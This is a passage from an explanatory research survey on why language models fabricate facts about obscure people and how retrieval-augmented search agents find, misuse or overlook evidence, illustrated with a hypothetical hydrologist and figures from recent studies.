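Where a model does have an inclination to decline, it may take effect too late. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied this in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible word a score. The team subtracted the highest score for a word that begins an abstention from the highest score for any other word:

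margin = best score for answering − best score for abstaining

The model tends to answer if the margin is positive. In one example with an unanswerable question, the margin was 3.25, which made the best answering word about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining word (e^3.25 ≈ 26). Components that favour answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that favour abstaining were mostly in later layers and often failed to outweigh them. On average, the margin was positive for 27% of unanswerable questions.

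Strengthening the abstaining components reduced unsupported answers from about 30% to 20% but also raised needless abstentions from 32% to about 42%. The team found similar components in two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters. The team's questions either had no definite answer or came with text that lacked the necessary information, so the figures may not apply to questions about obscure facts such as Varnholt's university.

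### How much the features explain

Steering shows that a feature can change an answer, but the model may not rely on that feature without steering. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested this with the features that Ferrando and colleagues had published. They reproduced the main steering result: turning up the "unknown" feature raised abstention on unknown names from 33% to 79%. But the published method pushes the feature far beyond any value it takes naturally. When Che and Li set the feature to a high but natural value at the name, abstention rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the extreme value there raised abstention by 12 points.

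They also compared questions that used a common name with questions that used a rare alias, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. The common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the model's whole internal state from the common name to the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the "known" feature recovered none of it. The internal state at the name therefore contains information about familiarity, but most of the information that affects accuracy lies outside that one feature.

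Che and Li got a better result in one direction with a broader measure, the average difference between Llama 3.1 8B's internal states for known and unknown names. Giving known names the value typical of unknown ones reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention. Giving unknown names the value typical of known ones removed only 7% of that difference, perhaps because other parts of the model carry the same information.

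Researchers can also read the signal accurately and still fail to control the behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an internal direction that perfectly separated real names from invented ones, but steering along it made fabrication worse. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the name into the answer and overwhelms the signal of doubt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), steering made a small Qwen model begin most of its wrong answers with the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third became actual refusals, because the model often went on to answer anyway.

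It still seems true that recognising a name makes a model more likely to answer, but the evidence that particular features are the main cause is much weaker. Most of these experiments also used models far smaller than today's leading chatbots, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

### Leading questions

Suppose the user asks instead, "Has Ilse Varnholt been accused of plagiarism again?" The word "again" assumes that someone accused her before, which linguists call a presupposition. Without "again", the question only raises the possibility of an accusation, but it still puts her name beside the word "plagiarism". Verbs such as "regret" also carry presuppositions. "Does Varnholt regret copying her thesis?" assumes that she copied it. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), a study of political questions, annotators judged whether models adopted or rejected false presuppositions.

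The model predicts its answer from the whole prompt, including the user's mistakes. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the resulting errors to learned associations between phrases. The words "Lion King" make "Elton John" a more likely continuation, and a false premise can likewise make a false answer more likely. In ordinary text, a question about repeated plagiarism is usually followed by a discussion of plagiarism.

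To avoid this, the model has to challenge the question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "can't answer" features are also active when the model corrects a user's premise. A familiar name might therefore make the model less likely to challenge a false premise, as well as less likely to admit ignorance, though this is an inference from how the features connect, not an experimental result.

Programming requests offer a clear test because a tester can ensure that no correct solution exists. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave 17 models 270 such requests. The models wrote code with no basis in reality in 54% of cases, refused in 31%, and responded sensibly without refusing in the remaining 15%, for instance by correcting a misspelt name. Ambiguity in the test does not explain their general reluctance to refuse, since they handled solvable requests well and wrongly refused only one of 1,547.

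The rate of invented code ranged from 23% for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B, a much older model, so accepting a false premise is far from inevitable. These percentages may not apply to questions about people. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) found that models also have difficulty rejecting false premises in ordinary language. Chatbots have described real people as accused of crimes when nobody had accused them.

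### How later sentences elaborate an early error

Once the chatbot has written that Varnholt studied at Delft, it predicts the next sentence partly from that claim. A Delft thesis on the Rhine delta and a job at a Dutch water institute both become more probable. If the model has accepted the premise about plagiarism, it may then supply a year, a university committee and a verdict.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that models sometimes defend an early error with claims they can recognise as false. They built three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer followed by a false explanation. When asked about these explanations separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. A model writing about Varnholt would benefit less from checking its claims one at a time, because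 it has no stored facts to check them against.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long answers, including biographies. In the smallest Qwen model (0.6 billion parameters), a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71.

The paper's title overstates the problem. The larger model made a false claim after a true one 29% of the time, compared with 74% for the smaller model. Even after a false claim, the larger model made another only about half the time, compared with about 80% for the smaller one. Larger models made fewer errors overall, but their errors clustered more.

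Clustering alone does not prove that one error causes the next, since a model may know little about part of a topic. To test this, Chakrabarti intervened after the first false claim, using a stronger model to steer the model writing the answer away from words on which the two disagreed by an unusual amount. This reduced false claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. The result is decent evidence that word choice after an error affects what follows, but it does not show that a model could make the correction without help.

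### Predicting errors from internal signals and repeated answers

The evidence that models have an internal signal for what they do not know is stronger for names than for individual facts. These experiments have encouraged the hope that developers need only find a way to read that signal. But when Ferrando and colleagues looked for a feature that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, the best one in a small Gemma model had an AUC of only 0.73. It was also active on sentences such as one about a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

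Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, to predict whether the model will answer correctly. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on trivia questions in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes predicted whether the answer would be right before the model had written anything, and they did so better than the model's stated confidence did.

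Obeso, Arditi and colleagues extended this to long answers in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025). They had a Claude model with web search label the names, dates and references in other models' answers as supported or not, then trained probes to flag unsupported ones while a model was writing them.

The main alternative is to ask the same question several times, as Kalai and colleagues did when they got three different birthdays. Semantic entropy turns this into a number. A program groups the answers by meaning and calculates

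entropy = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of answers in each group. If five attempts name five different universities for Varnholt, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61. If all five name Delft, it is zero.

The table compares the AUC of the two approaches. In the last row, the internal signal comes from a classifier that Nguyen and colleagues trained on the components they identified.

| What the method has to tell apart | Models | Internal signal | Semantic entropy |
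|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented athletes (Brzezinka) | Four Polish models, 1.5–11B | 0.94–0.98 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Right and wrong trivia answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Supported and unsupported details in long answers (Obeso and colleagues) | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Answerable and unanswerable questions (Nguyen and colleagues) | Ten models, 3–14B | 0.81–0.91 | 0.42–0.60 |

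Internal signals score highest in every row, but a high AUC can overstate how well a probe detects what a model knows. Kazei points out that the wording of a question often reveals how hard it is, so a probe may be detecting hard questions rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. In a small Qwen model, the internal state improved predictions of correctness by only 2.4 percentage points over the best prediction from the question alone. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement was 21 to 25 points on two sets of trivia questions. Kazei notes that Meta trained its Llama 3 models to decline questions they had confidently got wrong, while the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step.

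The Qwen model's refusals were also a poor indicator of which facts it lacked. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It refused none of the 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong.

Even the best probes would leave errors in a biography. The one that Obeso and colleagues built for Llama 3.3 70B caught about 72% of unsupported details when set to flag 10% of supported ones. If Varnholt's biography contained ten true details and ten false ones, the probe would miss about three of the false ones and flag one of the true ones. It has more trouble catching errors that wrongly connect real things, such as Varnholt and Delft, because neither name is invented. When the team made the model abstain whenever the probe flagged something, reducing false answers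 to SimpleQA questions by a meaningful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones.

Anyone who can query a chatbot can use semantic entropy, without access to the model's weights. Brzezinka also found it better than the simple activity measure at separating right from wrong answers about famous athletes, with an AUC of up to 0.87. But semantic entropy detects disagreement between answers, so it can miss a false answer that the chatbot gives consistently. Chakrabarti found that it was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one, probably because the earlier error narrows what can plausibly come next. The same problem can arise with the first claim. If most Dutch hydrologists in the training text studied at Delft, the chatbot may name Delft in all five attempts, and semantic entropy will not distinguish its guess about Varnholt from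 knowledge.

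## How a search-backed model finds evidence

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Where did Ilse Varnholt study?" The only page that names her university is a speaker biography on a conference website, which lists a doctorate from Wageningen. A chatbot that has not stored this fact can still answer correctly if it finds that page.

A search-backed model first decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query, and a search system matches the query to passages and may rerank the best matches. The model then reads those passages alongside the question and searches again if the answer is missing. The simplest RAG systems search exactly once for every question and use the user's own words as the query.

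### Deciding to search and writing the query

In commercial chatbots, search is usually a tool the model can choose to use. The model writes either an answer or a search request, and ordinary software runs the request and returns the results.

A good query here would be "Ilse Varnholt hydrologist doctorate". It contains her full name, her profession, which helps distinguish her from any namesakes, and the kind of fact the user wants. Models sometimes leave an essential detail out of the query. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the chief executive of the Open Knowledge Foundation as of 2016. The model searched for "OKF CEO" and answered Renata Avila, but the chief executive in 2016 was Pavel Richter. The query left out the year, so nothing in it would lead the search engine to favor pages from 2016.

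### Matching the query to passages

Search systems split long pages into short passages, or chunks, in advance so that a match leads to the few relevant sentences (*A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, 2025). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which introduced RAG, used a copy of Wikipedia cut into 21 million passages of 100 words each. Splitting can separate a fact from the name of the person it describes. If Varnholt's biography is long, the sentence about Wageningen may refer to her only as "she" and end up in a passage that doesn't contain her name.

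Keyword search looks for passages that share words with the query. The standard scoring method is BM25, whose formula appears in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). For each word in the query, one calculates

word score = IDF × f(k + 1) ÷ [f + k(1 − b + bL)]

and adds up the results. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. The constants k and b are typically 1.2 to 2.0 and 0.75.

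IDF gives rare words more weight. It is roughly the logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain the word. Among 21 million passages, the surname "Varnholt" gets a weight of about 13.9 if it occurs in 20, while "study" gets about 3.0 if it occurs in a million, so a match on "Varnholt" counts more than four times as much.

Repeating a search term adds little to a passage's score. With k at 1.2 and a passage of average length, the fraction after IDF is 1.0 for one mention, 1.38 for two and 1.96 for ten, and it can never exceed 2.2. This suits the question about Varnholt, since a passage that names her once doesn't score far below one that names her constantly. The main weakness of keyword search is that it misses paraphrases, such as "took her doctorate" when the search term is "study".

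In embedding search, a neural network called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Training makes the lists similar for texts with related meanings. Lewis and colleagues used one encoder for passages and another for questions. Their system scores each passage by the dot product of its embedding and the question's, multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. It encodes all the passages beforehand, so when a question arrives it only has to encode the question and find the passages with the highest scores.

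However, embedding search can do badly on rare names. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) includes the question "Where was Arve Furset born?" The Wikipedia article on Furset, a Norwegian composer and jazz musician, gives his birthplace as Askvoll. But the top result from embedding search was about Gard Agdi, a figure from legendary Norse genealogies, and the second was about a kidnapped queen. The embedding seems to have captured that the name was Scandinavian but not which person it referred to.

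*Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) reports that, overall, the top 20 passages contained the answer to 56.6% of questions of this type when retrieved with embeddings, 70.8% with keywords and 73.3% with both. When the researchers trained a second embedding model to imitate keyword search and combined it with the first, the figure rose to 74.0%. The problem therefore lay largely in how the original encoder had been trained, and newer encoders may handle names better. On other questions, embeddings were already much better than keywords. Lewis and colleagues' system got 44.0% right with embeddings and 31.8% with keywords on Natural Questions, a widely used set of general questions, although its encoder had already been trained on questions from that set.

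The choice of search method may matter less when a capable model can search repeatedly. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026) found that well-configured keyword search was competitive with embeddings in that setting. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of searches through computer code, found that how often a model edited the right files depended heavily on the model and barely on the search tool. Keyword search beat embeddings on about a quarter of the queries, but none of the methods tested could predict which ones. If the same is true of questions about people, running both searches is safer than choosing between them.

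### Reranking and reading

The first search compares a question with passages that the system encoded separately. A reranker processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect that a conference programme lists Varnholt as a session chair without mentioning her education. Reranking is too slow for millions of passages, so systems rerank only the best matches from the first search. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes one reranker that reasons explicitly about the candidates before ordering them. Reranking is optional, and Lewis and colleagues set records on several tests without it.

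The system then places the best passages in the prompt with the question. With the speaker biography in the prompt, "Wageningen" becomes a likely continuation of "She studied at", even if the model's parametric memory favours Delft. The model can still depart from the passage. Models also tend to overlook relevant text in the middle of long inputs, according to *SoK*, a survey of search agents (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026). This is one reason to supply a few good passages rather than many mediocre ones.

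### The original RAG formula

Lewis and colleagues combined the passages with a formula. Let x be the question, y an answer and z a passage. Then, summing over the K passages with the highest scores,

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

The model multiplies each passage's weight by the probability it assigns to the answer given that passage. The weight is proportional to e raised to the passage's dot-product score.

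Suppose the search for Varnholt returns two passages. The speaker biography has a weight of 0.7, and a model that reads it answers "Wageningen" with probability 0.9. The other passage is a programme for a meeting in Delft, with a weight of 0.3, and a model that reads it answers "Wageningen" with probability 0.1. The overall probability of "Wageningen" is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

If the search had swapped the weights of the two passages, the probability would be only 0.34, even though the model read each passage just as well. A small difference in scores can have this effect, since a lead of 0.85 is enough to split the weights 0.7 to 0.3.

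The formula also made it possible to train the search. Lewis and colleagues gave the system questions and answers but did not label the passages that contained the answers. When a passage made the right answer more probable, training increased its weight for that question. They trained the question encoder and the language model together but kept the passage encoder fixed, because changing it would have required re-encoding all 21 million passages.

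This version assumes that one passage supports the whole answer. A second version applies the weighted sum to each word or word fragment separately, so it can combine facts from several passages. Suppose two passages have equal weight. With one passage, the model gives the first half of an answer a probability of 0.9 and the second half 0.1. With the other passage, these probabilities are reversed. The first version then gives the full answer a probability of 0.09, and the second gives it 0.25. When asked for a quiz clue about Hemingway, the second version drew on one passage for *A Farewell to Arms* and another for *The Sun Also Rises*.

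On Natural Questions, the system, whose language model had 400 million parameters, got 44.5% right, compared with at most 36.6% for closed-book models with 11 billion. The most convincing evidence that its answers came from the passages is a test in which the team swapped one copy of Wikipedia for another without retraining the model. They asked about 82 world leaders' posts that had new holders between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 copy, the system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the copy and the year did not match, accuracy was 12% or less.

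Parametric memory still played some part. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system nevertheless got 11.8% of Natural Questions right.

### How today's search agents differ

Most later systems drop the weighted sum and put all the chosen passages into one prompt for the model to combine. They usually use a search engine that wasn't trained together with the model.

Search agents go further by letting the model control the search. Mishra and colleagues describe an agent as a loop that starts with only the user's question in working memory. At each step the model uses everything in working memory to choose an action, such as searching, reasoning, using another tool or stopping, and the system adds the result to the memory. When the model chooses to stop, it writes the answer. This design grew out of early systems such as WebGPT, which could search and browse for evidence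 before answering, and ReAct, which alternated reasoning with actions.

The loop helps when no single query leads to the answer. An agent looking for Varnholt might first find a programme that names the conference but not her university, then search the conference's website for speaker biographies. A system that searches once would have to answer from the programme. But errors can compound, as Mishra and colleagues also point out. If the agent mistakes another hydrologist's employer for Varnholt's, its next query may look for her at the wrong institution.

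### Why one good page can be enough

A model depends on repetition in its training data much more when it answers from memory than when it retrieves documents. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

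To check that the documents were the cause, the team trained a smaller model twice, once with the relevant documents for a sample of questions and once without them. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but made little difference on questions that had few, because the model got most of those wrong even with the documents.

Models from the GPT-Neo family were then given a 300-word passage containing the answer to each question. Rare facts were no longer harder for them, and accuracy was somewhat higher on rare facts than on common ones, probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler. People who could see the relevant text showed the same pattern.

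A model usually can't memorise Varnholt's university from a single mention in training. To answer from a passage, it only has to recognise which words answer the question. It learned that skill from other text, so it can use a passage about Varnholt that it has never seen before.

Kandpal and colleagues gave models the top three Wikipedia paragraphs from a keyword search, rather than a passage known to be right. Accuracy rose at every level of rarity, and most for rare facts, even though the search was slightly less likely to find the right paragraph when few documents mentioned the fact. These models are old, and newer ones recall more, but the basic advantage of retrieval does not depend on the model's age. A model that relies on a single page can repeat that page's errors in its answer.

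### When models choose to search

None of this helps if the model never searches. Kale tested how four models decide whether to search, in experiments run in August 2026 for a revised version of the paper. The models could search up to twice per question, and the prompt did not encourage searching. One set had 288 questions about facts that had changed after the models' training data ended, such as the current head of a company, so a model could answer them correctly only by searching.

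The last column of the table shows a simple alternative, in which a program ran a Google search for every question and gave the same model a summary of the top two results.

| Model | Questions on which it searched | Correct answers overall | Correct answers when a program always searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 87.5% | 68.4% | 87.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.0% | 60.8% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 71.4% | 90.9% |
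| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.9% | 66.2% | 88.1% |

Every answer that a model gave without searching was wrong, and these missed searches account for roughly a fifth to two-fifths of each model's errors. Always searching improved accuracy by 19 to 25 points, more than the missed searches can explain, so the set-up that always searched must also have found better evidence. Kale warns that the two set-ups differ in several ways, but the result is still a decent reason to make search compulsory when a user asks for facts about a person.

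Kale examined a sample of failed searches and found that, in three of the models, poor queries and poor sources each accounted for roughly 40–48% of failures. Only 11–16% were cases where the model had the right evidence and didn't use it. GPT-5 answered 81% of questions correctly when it searched once and 69% when it searched twice. This doesn't mean that the second search did harm, since models mostly search again when a question is difficult.

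Kale's other set contained 783 questions about older facts that the models could have learned in training. When GPT-5 chose not to search on these, it was right 92% of the time, so the choice was usually reasonable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only 79% of the time when it didn't search. Just having search available also made the models overconfident. The average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy widened from 10 to 27 percentage points.

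The question about Varnholt could be a harder case than either set. Words such as "currently" signal that a model needs fresh information, but "Where did Ilse Varnholt study?" has no such word, so the model has to detect that it lacks the fact. If its decision to search depends on the same sense of familiarity that can lead it to answer from memory, having seen her name in conference programmes might be enough to prevent a search. None of these studies tested this directly.

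### Searching to confirm a guess

A model that searches may be looking for support for an answer it already has. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) investigated this by first testing models without search tools on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions that are supposed to require long web searches. The best model still answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts, so a high score on BrowseComp partly reflects what a model remembers.

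Six models were then given a searchable library from which every document supporting the right answer had been removed. The remaining documents were irrelevant or only looked relevant. On average, the models answered 26.1% of questions correctly without search but only 6.2% with this library. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

The researchers conclude that agents use search mainly to confirm guesses and become lost when they cannot find confirmation. More than half of the agents' queries contained key information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a search result, and the share exceeded 60% late in the search. In the Varnholt example, an agent would search for "Ilse Varnholt Delft" because Delft seems likely, and then find the programme of the Delft meeting.

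The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret because the scores count only right answers. They don't show how often the models abstained and how often they replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Dropping a remembered answer because no source supports it is reasonable if the model then says it doesn't know, and would prevent many false statements about people. Using search to check a guess is also reasonable, unless the agent looks only for confirmation.

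LiveBrowseComp tests how well models search when they can't rely on memory. Each of its 335 questions depends on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Without search, every model answered fewer than 2% correctly. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points lower than their scores on BrowseComp. People solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the models' lower scores.

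The rankings also changed. Among the open models, GLM 5.1 had the best BrowseComp score (68.0%) and DeepSeek v3.2 the worst (51.4%), but on the new questions DeepSeek scored 37.6% and GLM 33.9%. The newer set is probably the better guide to how well a model answers questions about little-known people, because memory contributes so little to scores on it.

### A test on same-day news

In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the whole pipeline on simpler questions about very recent events. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they collected each day's stories from the BBC News services in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. A language model turned the stories into 25 questions per service per day, each with five possible answers. One question asked which city had hosted the second round of US-brokered peace talks between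 Ukraine and Russia. Six chatbots answered all 2,100 questions with search switched on.

Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% of the questions right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, got 69.0%. Gemini 3 Flash had written the questions, which may have helped it slightly. Without search, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51% and 61%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

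The answer options made the test easier. In a one-day check in April, the chatbots answered 86.9% of the questions correctly with the options and about 71% without them. The lower figure is more relevant to ordinary use, since people who ask a chatbot about someone rarely supply five possible answers.

The chatbots made 1,497 errors in the main test. Three language models sorted these by cause:

| What went wrong | Errors | Share |
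|---|---|---|
| Search found no relevant material, or too little | 581 | 38.8% |
| Search found a related source with different details | 490 | 32.7% |
| The chatbot had the right information but gave an unreadable answer | 137 | 9.2% |
| The chatbot overrode the evidence with its own reasoning or beliefs | 123 | 8.2% |
| The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place | 67 | 4.5% |
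| The chatbot misread the right source | 49 | 3.3% |
| The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information | 27 | 1.8% |
| The chatbot dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 23 | 1.5% |

Poor retrieval caused 71.5% of the errors, while misreading the right source caused 3.3%. If poor reading also includes overriding evidence, misattributing claims, confusing dates and dropping qualifiers, its share rises to 19.3%. These figures are approximate, because the three models that sorted the errors all agreed on only 54.5% of them. The chatbot can also cause poor retrieval, because it writes the search queries and chooses among the results.

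Kale's results point the same way, but *LiveBrowseComp* found that when a search returned a document supporting the right answer, agents used it within the next three steps less than a third of the time. The difference probably comes from the questions. A news story usually states the answer outright, while a useful document in a long search may supply only one step toward the answer, which makes its importance easier to miss.

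Many of the errors in the second row of the table came from published sources. One BBC Hindi story put the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors at 7%, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. A chatbot that repeated the English figure was marked wrong even though it had a source, so the test's error rate doesn't measure factual hallucination.

Hindi had the lowest accuracy, at 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other languages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The team sent all its queries from US servers, which may have made this worse, and the Hindi service also carried more local stories. The searches that found nothing useful often concerned village-level incidents or statements by people with little coverage in English. Chatbots would probably do even worse on questions about someone like Varnholt, since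 BBC stories are relatively easy to find on the web.

The 1,497 errors don't include answers to questions with false premises, which Suzgun and colleagues tested separately. Over four days, they altered one detail in each of 100 English questions and put them to four of the chatbots. One story had attributed a figure of 53% to the Center for Progressive Reform, and the altered question attributed it to the Heritage Foundation. The answer options included both 53% and "insufficient information to answer". Accuracy fell from 88–96% on ordinary questions to 19–70% on the altered ones, with GPT-5 the lowest and Grok 4 the highest. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro, the best at noticing false premises, accepted it 20% of the time.

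Noticing the error did not guarantee a correct answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% of the premises. The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the error rates are much higher than one would expect in everyday use. But the way the chatbots failed is relevant to accusations against real people. According to Suzgun and colleagues, the chatbots tended to treat the user's version of events as fact and then search for information that fitted it. Given the leading question about Varnholt and plagiarism, a chatbot might search for "Ilse Varnholt plagiarism new accusation".

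## How closely answers follow the evidence found

The chatbot can describe Ilse Varnholt's education wrongly even when the search has put the speaker biography listing her doctorate from Wageningen in the prompt. Its answer depends not only on that page but also on its parametric memory and the text it has already written.

The chatbot may write "Delft" from memory even though the page says "Wageningen". Or it may copy "Wageningen" correctly but add "in 2009, with a thesis on the Rhine delta", because biographies usually give a year and a topic after a university, even though this page gives neither. It may merge two passages and credit her with the next speaker's prize. It may also name the right university but link to a page that never mentions her degree. A reader who doesn't open the link won't notice any of these errors.

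Such errors were a minority in the tests by Kale and by Suzgun and colleagues, where poor retrieval caused most of the failures. But each question in those tests called for one fact. A biography or a legal memo can contain dozens of claims, and the retrieved pages rarely cover them all.

### Real references with unsupported content

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested longer answers. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Every request included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

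For all topics except programming, a judge model then took up to five claims from each answer, searched the web and read the cited sources in full, including PDFs. It checked whether the cited work existed and matched the details given, and then whether it supported the claim. A claim that failed either check counted as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but wrongly said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA requires answers that do not change over time.

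The table gives the results for questions about research papers. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often claims went beyond their source, excluding claims with a bad reference.

| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported content | Either failure | Unsupported content among claims with a good reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% | 74% |
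| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 49% |

Search nearly eliminated bad references for both models, but it improved the content of GPT-5.2's claims much less. Even when GPT-5.2 searched and correctly cited a real paper, about half the time the paper did not support the claim.

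The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Opus 4.5's content errors fell much less than its reference errors. This is true proportionally, as content errors fell by 65% and reference errors by 82%. But content errors fell more in percentage points, by 54 points compared with 32. They remain the larger problem because they were so common to begin with.

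One likely reason for the gap is that a paper's title appears in many places online, while its detailed findings usually appear only in the full text. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. A model may therefore have seen only a title and a short extract, and it has to fill in the rest or leave it out. According to Fan and colleagues, Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT cited research papers much more often, which probably explains part of the difference between them. Opus 4.5's lower error rate may come partly from citing sources that are easier to read.

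A claim can be true even if the cited page does not support it, so these percentages are not rates of false statements. The test therefore does not support The Decoder's description of the result as incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. The judge is also imperfect, so a gap of a few points between two models is little evidence of a real difference. On about 120 claims that two people had checked by hand, the judge agreed with them on 97% of references but only 87.9% of content decisions.

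Averaged over all four topics, search cut the hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% for Opus 4.5 and from 53.8% to 38.2% for GPT-5.2. Opus 4.5's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines but rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%, on programming, where the judge marked whole answers. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

Error rates also tended to rise with each turn of a conversation, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again in later turns. Once a model has written a bad citation, it builds on it, as it does with an early error within a single answer.

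### Legal research tools

Vendors of legal research software have advertised their products as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading tools and found that they still hallucinated. Fan and colleagues took 200 legal questions from that study and had a model write another 50 based on California bar exams. One question is whether a witness at a mechanic's trial for assaulting a nurse may testify that, the night before the alleged assault, the mechanic had talked of going to visit his mother in a distant city.

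Search helped less with these legal questions than with research papers or medical guidelines. With search, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0%, but GPT-5.2's rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. These are general chatbots searching the open web, so the figures don't measure how well today's specialised legal products work. They still show that access to real sources doesn't justify promising no hallucinations. Retrieval can ensure that a cited case exists, but the case must also support the lawyer's argument, and a misreading is harder to spot when the case name is real.

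### Citations in AI search engines

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (Columbia Journalism Review, March 2025) describes a test of a more basic skill, whether a chatbot can identify where a piece of text came from. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University chose ten articles from each of 20 news publishers and gave an excerpt from each article to eight search tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, for a total of 1,600 queries. Each tool had to name the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The team used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original among its first three results.

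The tools often gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined. They invented links and cited copied or syndicated versions of articles instead of the originals. Paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than free ones, and a licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee a correct citation.

Some of the publishers blocked AI companies' crawlers, so the tools could not always be expected to find the original article, but they could still have declined to answer. A year later, Fan and colleagues measured low rates of bad references, which suggests that invented links have become less common. However, their task was different, because a model writing its own answer can choose sources it has found, while the tools the Tow Center tested had to find one particular article.

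A link to a copied news article matters to the person the article describes, because the copy may keep an error after the original publisher corrects it.

### When the passages fall short

A search for where Varnholt studied might return only the programme of the Delft meeting, which lists her as a speaker. The programme is relevant but doesn't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should ask whether retrieved text is sufficient, a stricter test than relevance. By the paper's definition, text is sufficient if it supports some plausible answer to the question.

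The paper illustrates the definition with a question about which country Ali lives in. The statement "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend, it becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. A page that wrongly gives Varnholt's university as Leiden would count as sufficient, so such a check doesn't protect against false pages.

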